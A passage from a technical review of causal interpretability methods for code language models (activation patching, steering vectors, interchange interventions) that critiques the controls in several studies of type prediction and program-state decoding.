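The model should fill the gap with `a` on the left and `b` on the right. The researcher runs the model on both programs, copies the hidden state of the gap marker at one layer from the right-hand run into the left-hand one, and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to `b`, something in the copied state affects the choice. It may not be the type, because the state in a late layer may already contain the answer `b`, and copying it would then change the output regardless of how the model had worked it out.

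A narrower test copies only the part that a probe reads. If w is the direction that separates text from whole numbers, the new state is

h_left + [w · (h_right − h_left) / ‖w‖²] w.

Gorgone and Carcassi name activation patching as future work and acknowledge that their linear probes cannot prove a causal role.

The third method, steering, replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v with the mean-difference method, as in the studies of code correctness.

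| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Removal | The removed directions contain little besides the property, and the model has no other copy of it |
| Copying | The two runs differ only in the property, at least in the part copied |
| Steering | The vector represents the property, and later layers can process the new state normally |

### Steering type predictions

Lucchetti and Guha applied steering to type annotations in real Python and TypeScript code. They collected programs for which StarCoderBase predicted a missing annotation correctly, then edited each one without changing its behaviour until the prediction was wrong. The steering vector is the average hidden state of the gap marker in the originals minus its average in the edited versions. They added this vector at five neighbouring layers while the model processed other edited programs that it had got wrong. The table shows the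 percentage of Python predictions that became correct for the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models.

| Edit | 1B, steering | 1B, random vector | 7B, steering | 7B, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Remove other annotations | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| All of these | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

The random vectors are an essential control, because a prediction that starts out wrong can only improve. Some predictions were probably so close to correct that almost any disturbance could correct them. Compared with the random vectors, steering worked very well for renamed types but only slightly for renamed variables. For TypeScript programs with renamed variables, steering corrected 29% and the random vector 26%, a difference that chance could explain.

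Lucchetti and Guha conclude that code models have a sound mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits cause them to misidentify the task. This conclusion has the least support from the results for renamed variables, which are the most relevant to whether a model infers types from names. If the model had relied on the name `config` to predict `dict`, renaming the variable would remove that evidence, and pushing the model towards type prediction in general could not restore it.

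As Lucchetti and Guha note, the vector also cannot represent a particular type, because it is the same for every program, whether the answer is `int` or `str`. The experiment therefore shows that something in the hidden state affects type prediction, but not that the model uses a representation of `int` like the one a type probe would detect. If the edited programs led the model to predict unfamiliar new names, the vector may have had its large effect on renamed types by making such names less likely. A list of its wrong answers before steering would show how often the model predicted such names.

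Vectors from one language also worked in the other. For renamed types, the TypeScript vector corrected 85% of Python predictions, compared with 90% for the Python vector. With all edits combined, the TypeScript vector corrected 27% and the Python vector 36%, so the TypeScript vector achieved just over half of the Python vector's gain over the random vector.

Lucchetti and Guha also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types, which gave about the same accuracy as steering. They take this as a further sign that steering acts on the part of the model responsible for the task. But two methods can correct the same share of errors in different ways.

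### Can the model's own layers decode the answer?

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compare a probe with the model's remaining layers. They generated 24,300 short Python programs, each followed by a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, which the model has to complete with a single digit. At every layer, a linear probe tries to predict the digit from the hidden state of the last token. They then copy the same hidden state into a run on the comment alone and let the remaining layers produce the digit. Because the comment itself biases the model towards certain digits, they subtract the scores the model gives when no state is copied in.

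In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the average gap between the first layer where the probe is right and the first where both methods are right is 10.7 layers. Across 16 models, the gap ranges from 24% to 42% of the model's depth. Chen and colleagues call this interval "brewing", because the probe can already decode the answer from a layer's state but the model's own layers can't yet do so from that state alone.

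The size of the gap depends partly on how it was measured. The first layer where both methods are right can never come before the first layer where the probe is right, so even random errors would produce a positive average gap. (When each method was scored separately, the probe was right first or at the same layer in 74.2% of programs.) The answers are also unevenly distributed over the ten digits, so a probe that always guessed the most common digit would count as decoding the answer at the first layer whenever that digit was correct. Requiring three correct layers in a row left the average gap at about ten layers, but a constant guess would pass that test too.

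A state that fails in the stripped run may still be useful in the original one, where later layers can attend to the program again. Chen and colleagues checked this by keeping the program and blocking the comment's access to it after a given layer. Accuracy rose and fell across layers in nearly the same way as in the stripped run (correlation 0.98). This supports the method, but both versions measure only whether the state is sufficient without the program. Of the 8,255 programs for which the two methods were never right at the same layer, the model still answered 17.7% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

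Chen and colleagues also intervened on programs where both methods had been right at some layer but the final answer was wrong. Mixing 30% of the earlier state into a slightly later layer corrected 47.8% of the answers on average, while replacing the later state entirely with the earlier one corrected only 10.4%. As a control, they mixed earlier states into programs the model had answered correctly, and 60 to 96% of these answers stayed correct, depending on the task. They take this as evidence against a general correcting effect, but the control can't test for one because the answers were already right. Mixing in the state of an unrelated program would be a better control, comparable to the random vectors in the steering study.

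The researchers did use an unrelated program in another test. Models often solve a loop correctly but fail when the same steps are written out one by one. The researchers ran the model on matching pairs of these programs and copied the output of one part of a late layer from the loop run into the written-out run. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and the MLP processes each token separately. The table covers 70 pairs in which the model had answered the written-out version incorrectly.

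| Copied into the written-out version | Gap in the correct digit's score closed (%) | Answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layers 25 and 26, matching loop | 82.6 | 18.6 |
| MLP output, layer 26, matching loop | 59.8 | 1.4 |
| MLP output, layer 26, unrelated program | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Attention output, layer 26, matching loop | 10.9 | 0.0 |

The fair comparison is between the unrelated program and the single-layer copy from the matching loop. On that comparison, the matching loop closed about twice as much of the gap, not nearly three times as much. The difference could come from the loop's computation, but the matching loop also has the same correct answer, and copying so close to the last layer may simply insert that digit. Copying from a different program with the same answer would show how much the loop's computation adds.

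### What an intervention can break

Removing the directions that reveal one property can also remove information about others. In Python, code inside a loop is always indented, so directions that reveal the loop probably reveal the indentation too. If the output changes after their removal, either property could be responsible. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully when the removed property was part of speech, but reached only 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, so that removal had taken other information too. These results also somewhat overstate the recovery, because adding the labels and retraining improves word prediction by three to four points even when nothing has been removed.

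A removal that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues removed only what linear probes could find, and later layers can rebuild a property from whatever remains. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Removing phrase boundaries from the last layer did no harm, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. A claim that a model does not use a property should therefore rest on removals at several layers, with a check that the property stays removed.

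Copying and steering can produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. Complete replacement gave poor results in Chen and colleagues' study, but rescaling the copied state to the usual length raised the success rate from 10.4% to 31.5%, which is consistent with this concern. Lucchetti and Guha raise the related concern that a disturbance might trigger a backup mechanism instead of acting on the intended one. Random vectors as long as the steering vector are a good check on both concerns. It also helps to use the smallest change that works and to measure the effect on outputs that should stay the same.

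These controls make a positive result more convincing, though they can't guarantee that the altered state represents only the intended property. Still, even an imperfect intervention tests whether changing the hidden state affects the output, which no probe score can do.

### Probe capacity returns

Some causal tests check for a more detailed match between a network and an algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a code model first determines an argument's type and then chooses the function. An alignment map φ translates hidden states into numbers, some of which stand for the type. The researcher replaces these with the corresponding numbers from another program, translates back with the inverse of φ, and checks whether the network's choice of function now matches the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

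The map has to be learned, which raises the same problem as a powerful probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm. Two of these conditions are that different inputs give different hidden states and that some hidden state leads to each possible output. A flexible map can then work like a lookup table. It assigns each program the type that the algorithm requires, and after the replacement it returns a hidden state from which the network gives the required answer.

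Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on a task where a language model has to name the person who receives something in a sentence. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on networks with random weights. A perfect causal match can therefore be as uninformative as a perfect probe score on an untrained network.

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids this result. In support of this restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations. This evidence is not decisive, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some of them link unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the expected variable. For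 example, the subject's gender can appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural.

Probing studies already use the remedies. A researcher can fit the map on some programs and test it on others, repeat the analysis on an untrained network, and report how complex the map had to be. Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training progressed, so the map's complexity may distinguish trained from untrained networks even when accuracy doesn't.

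The theorem is much less of a threat to simpler interventions. Copying a whole hidden state involves no learned map, and a steering vector computed as an average difference cannot adapt to each program.

### When use matters

Anyone who wants to explain why a model wrote a certain line, or to correct the model by changing its hidden states, needs evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. If the model does not use the direction that a type probe reads, shifting the hidden states along that direction will not fix a type error.

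A monitor doesn't need evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, as long as its warnings are right on new code. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about systems that take a model's hidden states as input, where what matters is which information the states contain, not how it got there. Chen and colleagues outline such a monitor, which is meant to recognise successful computations without access to the right answer. It uses signals such as how well the probe and the model's own layers agree in the last quarter of the network.

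Whether the model uses a signal can still matter indirectly when the model changes. Fine-tuning may alter a signal that the monitor reads but the model doesn't use, without visibly changing the model's answers, so developers should retest the monitor after every update. A signal that the model's output depends on might survive fine-tuning better, but this would also need to be tested.
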